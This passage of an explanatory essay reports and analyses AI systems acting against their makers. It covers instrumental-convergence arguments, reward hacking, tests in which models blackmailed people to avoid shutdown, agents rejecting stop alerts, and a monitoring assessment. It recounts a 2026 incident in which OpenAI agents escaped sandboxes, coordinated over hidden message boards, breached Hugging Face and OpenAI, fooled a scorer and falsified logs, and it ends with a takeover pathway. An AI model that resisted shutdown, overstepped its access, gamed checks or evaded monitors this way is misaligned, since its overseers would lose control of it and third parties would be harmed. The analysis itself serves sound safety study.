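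The simple formula leaves out the tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes them, along with the effort wasted when many copies of an AI researcher pursue the same idea. In its model, progress accelerates when λ × m is greater than β. Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ discounts extra effort to allow for duplication. The term m measures how strongly research capacity responds to better AI. It equals the smaller of two rates: how fast effective computing power grows, and how fast automation reduces the share of tasks that still need people. If even a small part of the work continues to need people, faster AI on the rest soon stops helping.

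### The computing bottleneck

The main objection to the idea that AI research could speed itself up is that researchers need chips to train models and test their ideas. A company could make as many copies of an AI researcher as its hardware can run, but the copies would not give it more chips for experiments. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same machines.

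Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that more thought can partly replace computing power. Better researchers could choose more promising experiments, run them on a smaller scale and stop the bad ones early. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, computing power and labour were strong substitutes, so AI research could speed itself up without many more chips. But the result depends on how large the experiments must be. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments near the size of the largest models, computing power may remain the limit even after AI takes over the researchers' work.

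Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but that helps less if experiments have to keep growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers the case in which experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. It is still unclear whether experiments do need to grow in this way, and the disagreement is largely about that question.

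But a company can keep buying chips while its AI improves the software. A few years of much faster progress would matter for safety even if progress then slowed. The computing bottleneck is therefore a better argument against an intelligence explosion within weeks than against a dangerous acceleration over several years.

METR tested how well AI models do research when computing power is hardly a constraint. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the task, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. They had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 percent. The AI models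 were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $3,300 at most, above which people achieved more for the same money. So a shortage of good ideas was holding the agents back, even with ample computing power, when METR published these results in July 2026. Companies have since released much stronger models.

### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how much research AI now does. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) adds that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work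 with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

Agents do some parts of the job much better than others. They succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers OpenAI's figures up to the summer, reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed needed a human to intervene at least once.

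People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited it with key insights, and another said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training researchers still attributed all their ideas to people. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

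None of this measures whether using AI for research makes AI improve faster. METR tried to find out during 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, who remained in charge.

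Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the pace of progress rose by far less. Self-reports are often too high, but even an accurate one could be consistent with the smaller rise. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1.8 times faster. Further gains would then have to come mostly from speeding up the unchanged half.

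METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power for experiments that would stop further acceleration within 12 months. That would be important evidence against the computing objection, but outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was also unsure of its conclusion. It said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

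There are other explanations for at least some of the speed-up. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," McCandlish wrote, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

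In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants that system to work under human supervision, and says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

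Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It has set this threshold instead of a target date, and in August 2026 it did not believe it had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic already had.

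## Why a trained system might act against its makers

An AI that could work alone for months, or speed up its own improvement, would be no threat as long as it did what people wanted. Skynet's abilities became dangerous because its goals conflicted with its operators'. Someone could give a real system such goals on purpose, but it is less obvious how a company trying to build a helpful system could end up with a hostile one.

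### The argument from instrumental goals

The best-known explanation involves no malice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The argument has four steps:

1. The robot takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If someone turns it off, it will win no more games.
3. It therefore has a reason to stop people from turning it off, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.
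4. Extra computers, energy and materials would help it win more games, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Harm to people does not count against this, because the goal mentions only chess.

A robot whose only goal was to play chess would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Survival and resources are instrumental goals, worth pursuing because they help with almost any further aim. Omohundro called them "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), but Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), thought the word misleadingly suggested an inner urge. People file tax returns without any drive to do so, because trouble over taxes would interfere with most of their other plans.

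Bostrom's version combines two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. This possibility doesn't establish which goals are likely. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping their current final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

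The second item on the list gives an AI a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If its developers retrained it to do something else, it would calculate fewer digits, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist retraining. It would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without people, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had not. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore limited evidence about how it would behave with more power.

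Bostrom also set limits on the argument. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or faces rivals as strong as itself. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Knowing that an agent has a reason to seek resources is also not enough to predict what it will do to get them.

### Three times in four

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. It examines which actions would be best under most possible goals, rather than under a single goal such as winning at chess.

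Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one lasting outcome, or keep running, which leaves three other outcomes within reach. Each of the four outcomes has a random value, drawn independently from the same range, and the agent chooses the one with the highest value. Each outcome is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent avoids shutdown three times in four. If the agent can reach n outcomes by continuing to run, its chance of avoiding shutdown is n/(n+1). With a thousand such outcomes, that is 99.9 percent.

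The result holds even if the values are not drawn at random. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them the highest value falls on an outcome where the agent keeps running, and in six it falls on shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. When one choice leads to a larger set of lasting outcomes than another, it tends to be the better choice under most rearrangements of the rewards.

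"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the best value an agent can reach, averaged over many possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 after shutdown, when only one outcome is left, 2/3 with two outcomes to choose from and 3/4 with three. "Seeking power" in this sense can mean no more than keeping options open. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts would be best under most ways of scoring the game, even ones unrelated to the real scoring. Being caught leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes available.

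The theorem covers agents that always choose perfectly, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

### Trained goals are not random draws

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are chosen at random, and still finds Bostrom's conclusion too strong. Such an agent would be biased toward actions with more predictable results, toward keeping its present desires, and toward actions that leave it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward gaining resources, technology or intelligence.

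Keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires would probably choose roulette. Gallow adds that an agent can be biased toward an action and still be unlikely to take it. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

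Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the assumption of random desires. He argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI, when the important question is what will happen given the choices they make. In the four-outcome example, if training reliably gave shutdown the highest value whenever an authorised person asked for it, the agent would accept every such request, however many other outcomes were open. If the agent instead valued the three running outcomes equally, so that one random value applied to all three, it would avoid shutdown only half the time.

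Thorstad's other main objection is that a tendency to seek power is much weaker than a plan for conquest. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would pursue power so single-mindedly that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same point. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the risk seriously but are sympathetic to this objection. They compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

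Both objections have replies. Turner and colleagues accept that designers aim for good rewards, but suspect that it is hard to specify rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because it is often impossible to say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The concept becomes more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That describes Skynet, which already controlled the missiles, much better than it describes an agent that people could switch off as soon as it misbehaved.

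The bank example also depends on Thorstad already caring about other people. An AI would have comparable values only if training had produced them. Thorstad replies that current systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so nobody should simply assume that a far more intelligent one would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. But understanding a rule does not guarantee following it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model facing decommissioning noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead anyway.

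Gallow considers it most plausible, of the items on Bostrom's list, that a rational agent would protect its goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require even this. The philosophical argument is therefore good evidence that a powerful agent with one unlimited goal would be dangerous, but weak evidence that a company's training would produce such an agent, because that depends on how training works in practice.

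### How training produces unintended aims

Reward hacking can arise because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including cheating that scores as well as honest work. As a simple example, if the goal of Omohundro's chess robot were to raise an internal counter of games won, the robot could change the counter without playing.

Agents that write software now do similar things. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 failed for 15 steps to set up a server and then deleted the script meant to check its work. GPT-5 mini could not build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers needed to pass the test. Grok 4 Fast almost never cheated, but it usually gave up on a hard task after four or five steps. It completed at most 43 percent of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 reached 75 percent. Customers pay for agents that persist, so commercial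 pressure favours the agents most likely to discover such shortcuts.

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is sound, as the game-playing agent did when it learned to go to the coin's usual place. More varied training would have exposed that mistake. But no company can safely train a system in the situation that matters most, where it has a real opportunity to take control and nobody could stop it. Developers have to infer how a model would act in that situation from how it acts when the stakes are lower.

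What a model learns from alignment training also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could go through identical alignment training and come out with different values because they had previously been trained on documents discussing different versions of a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. This gives developers another way to influence a model's values, but they cannot predict those values from the alignment training alone.

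None of these faults amounts to a plan against humanity. A model that deletes a test script gets a better result on one task, and nothing in the SysAdmin tests suggests that it was preparing for anything larger. The faults are relevant to Skynet because an agent working for months toward a badly chosen score would have more reason and more time to interfere with the people who could correct the score.

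### Testing for power-seeking

Azarm and colleagues tested whether agents take more power than a job requires. They had seven models from four companies administer a simulated computer system. Each run had ten tasks in a row, such as creating an account that would let an auditor read certain files. The agent could do this with the access it already had. The researchers counted it as power-seeking if the agent also gave itself permanent, unrestricted access.

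Some instructions warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests, some told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts, some did both and some did neither. Each model did ten runs in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. After this correction, rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was partly due to confusion, because the model often began the next job in the queue without instructions and guessed what to do. The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1 percent with the threat alone and 2 percent with neither message. When Azarm and colleagues told a model to gain extra access and ignore termination signals, the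 judge flagged all 40 runs, so the test could detect obvious cases.

These results count against the idea that any capable agent will grab power at the first opportunity. They are less reassuring about long projects, since each task allowed at most 25 steps. Power-seeking occurred 8.7 percent of the time in tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1 percent in those that took five or fewer. The results also may not apply to newer models, since those tested date from 2025 and early 2026.

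More troubling, the agents often refused to stop when ordered to. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert, with the correct verification code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40 percent of runs. Claude's stated reason was that the alert was an impostor's trick, partly because it arrived as an ordinary user message. GPT-5.2 asked for signed credentials that did not exist in the system.

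Azarm and colleagues did not count these refusals as power-seeking. It is also unclear why models resisted shutdown in tests in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a study in which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined whether the cause was self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. If the cause is a misunderstanding, clearer instructions and better authentication may be enough to correct it, but the cause matters much less to an operator who urgently needs the agent to stop.

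Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, used 29 sets of tests to score 13 models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores together. They also ran each model through 400 simulated cases, and counted a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective without an AI monitor noticing. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' failure rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Alibaba's Qwen models showed stronger misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before answering. Both the tests and the simulated cases were artificial, so the study is better evidence that models differ than of how often any of them would cause harm in real use.

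### What changed after the blackmail tests

The best-known evidence of AI systems acting against people comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Models from several companies served as agents in fictional firms. In one scenario, the agent had access to company emails showing that an employee was about to decommission it and was having an affair. Models often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

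The tests are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of Claude, because Claude Opus 4.5 and later models were trained differently, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on them. Kutasov and colleagues traced the original behaviour mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave, much of which probably came from science fiction.

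Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Adding explanations of why the good action was right lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent.

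An indirect method worked as well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount of data. In its training examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. The misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

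This is the best evidence against the view that training can teach a model only to pass a particular test. The models were trained on advising people through dilemmas, and the improvement carried over to a very different situation, in which they faced a dilemma themselves and had the power to act. The result also counters part of the argument from instrumental goals, because the trained models still had a goal that shutdown would frustrate, yet they almost never used blackmail to protect it.

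But some of the training did not carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never used blackmail, yet it misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in a model whose other training encouraged it. They also said Anthropic's checks could not rule out that Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action in some situations.

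### Whether the models are playing a role

A common objection to the blackmail tests is that their scenarios read like thrillers. Given an affair, a threatened shutdown and an inbox containing the evidence, blackmail is the obvious next scene, so a model trained to continue text might write it without having any goal of its own.

Anthropic's findings partly support this. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to the Claude character. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and even Opus 4.5 did so.

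If role-play causes the blackmail, the rate in such a test is a poor estimate of how often an agent would try it in an ordinary office. The behaviour would also depend on cues in the situation, which makes a patient, consistent campaign like Skynet's less likely. But if an agent with access to real email tried blackmail while playing a part, the threat would still be real, and role-play would offer no protection if the part were a hostile AI.

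Models can also behave better than usual because they recognise a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 got a seemingly excellent score of zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but researchers then found that the model had realised it was being tested. Contrived tests can therefore overstate the danger if a model is acting out a story, and understate it if the model suspects it is being tested.

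Evidence from outside such tests avoids some of these problems. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organisations, and an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. These incidents do not establish that the models were seeking power or survival.

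## How a company could lose control of its own agents

An agent with the wrong goal can do only limited damage if its operator notices and switches it off. AI companies run large numbers of agents on their own computers, often with unreleased models and fewer safeguards than their customers get. An agent could therefore get out of control inside the company that built it before anyone outside knew it existed. METR examined this risk at four companies in early 2026. A few months later, agents at one of them broke out of their test environment.

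### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning these models write out as they work, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

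"Means" refers to the agents' capabilities. They were strong at software but much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, which a hidden deployment would also require.

To judge agents' motives, METR relied mainly on how they had behaved in real work and evaluations, and gave little weight to staged tests like the blackmail scenarios. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

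An agent's opportunity to escape a company's control depends on the company's safeguards. The best models could not do hard tasks without reasoning in ordinary language, which monitoring software could read. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the human equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

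METR judged that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR disclosed the limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact or anonymise unpublished details about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers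 cannot tell which had the weakest monitoring, even though weak monitoring at one company could be enough for a serious loss of control. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, unlike under some earlier agreements.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The incident that followed mostly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents in training and testing were supposed to work alone. Each had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and many had no internet access. But the agents could install programs from a software store that OpenAI ran on its own network, and many agents shared that store.

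On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it relied on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept trying, but failed to reach the internet through the software store. Four days later, in another training run, an agent left a note in the store asking others to upload a file it needed. More agents found these notes and added their own, until the store had become a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

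At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and get into the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

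The agents then used the store so heavily that it crashed on July 4. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the agents' communication had been. OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests resume on July 7.

### Twelve hundred agents

One of these tests was ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can break into software. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to keep working for days.

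Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the rebuilt store to post a request for help. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that its models had never solved.

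The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. The one that started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. They also got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and overwrote shared files. The investigators thought the group accomplished things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, though it was far from the single mind of the films.

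On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords and access keys that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the next day. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

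Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI investigated its agents and found the connection only after another security alert, on July 19. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

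By then, the breach was about a week old (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That is a long time, because the agents had gone from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they already had a way to get the answers to their test. The first accounts, however, described them as trying to steal the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

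But the agents had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They worked together mostly on fooling this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, on a small scale and apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people.

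The early accounts were partly right. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60 percent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 percent. These figures are approximate because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also had to delegate much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

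The agents could have passed without this effort by submitting the flags they had already generated, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. This weakens the case for safety plans that rely on AI agents to report one another.

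OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the unreleased model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some of this reward hacking earned high scores. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams, and neither teamwork nor persistence is an obviously dangerous trait to train.

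### The attack on OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. Between July 13 and July 19, they moved further into its internal network and gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra found material that earlier agents had left in the software store. They used it to regain administrator access there, without any other agent having to recruit them.

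This attack matters more to the question of losing control than the one on Hugging Face, because a company relies on its internal systems to watch its agents and shut them down. It is also the part of the incident that outsiders have examined least. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues study only the period ending July 13. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

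The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, pointed out that the public evidence did not rule out that, after July 12, the agents had set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI or copied their own weights to outside computers. Patel doubted that they had, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That is reasonable for reckless agents, but agents trying to stay hidden would not have caused such visible damage. OpenAI's response is a better reason for doubt. The company stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the whole cluster. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack, although it found another version from the same model family still running on July 29.

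### Other escapes

In the weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained access to outside systems during internal testing. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes these incidents as apparently smaller in scope and reports that Anthropic asked METR to help find out what had gone wrong.

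Researchers also discovered that OpenAI agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board since May. It held roughly 18,000 messages, some about how to cheat on tests. The agents had also posed as one of the site's administrators.

METR had already documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes only known cases, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, but it makes a fault peculiar to one model or company an unlikely explanation. Newer models still behave this way. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, the model attacked simulated suppliers of open-source software, CBS News reports.

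### Cotra's route from a rogue deployment to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra had in mind a takeover that begins with the AI company itself:

1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment on the company's computers.
2. They draw in newer and more capable models as the company develops them, and try to make those models serve the group's interests.
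3. Together they compromise the company's security and monitoring, which makes it easier for the deployment to grow.
4. The company hands more and more work to its AI systems, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of future models.
5. By then, governments and armed forces may depend completely on these systems, and the group can use that dependence to seize power by force.

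In this scenario, the agents stay in the data centres where they already run, and people keep supplying them with electricity, money and better models. The agents do not need to break into a missile base or copy themselves around the world. The last step resembles the handover of strategic defences to Skynet in *Terminator 2*.

Cotra expected that the best agents would probably be capable of the first step, a rogue deployment, within six months, by the end of February 2027. Cotra did not predict a takeover by that date. The "more than 50%" is a rough judgement, not a probability, of how far agents' behaviour has moved from the simple cheating of early 2026 toward what a takeover would require. In early 2026, a typical offender was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Cotra compared that cheating with a takeover on the number of agents involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious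 and long-term their unwanted goals were, and how much they deceived.

### Was it more than halfway?

Several facts support a lower figure. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not using it on the original tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI tested this with hindsight, after improving the monitors used in its investigation specifically to recognise this kind of behaviour.

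Even with the hundredfold reduction, some agents might still attack, because companies run so many. If the reduction had applied equally to each of the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven would have had much less help from one another and probably would not have got nearly as far, but a single agent started the message board. Companies will also keep testing models with some safeguards off, because they need to know what the models can do without them.

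A more serious objection is that an AI takeover needs agents that still want power after their immediate task is over. These agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published evidence shows that they wanted anything lasting beyond it. The main coordinator appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack failed to produce what it needed. Agents that accepted what they called "permadeath" for the sake of an experiment were hardly pursuing Bostrom's instrumental goal of survival, at least as individuals.

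The agents did pursue other instrumental goals. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. Some worked to gain general capabilities with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Much as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot, a narrow goal led the agents to acquire resources that belonged to other people. Agents nearing the end of their budgets also passed on what they had learned, so the group's project outlasted individual agents without requiring any of them to have a lasting goal.

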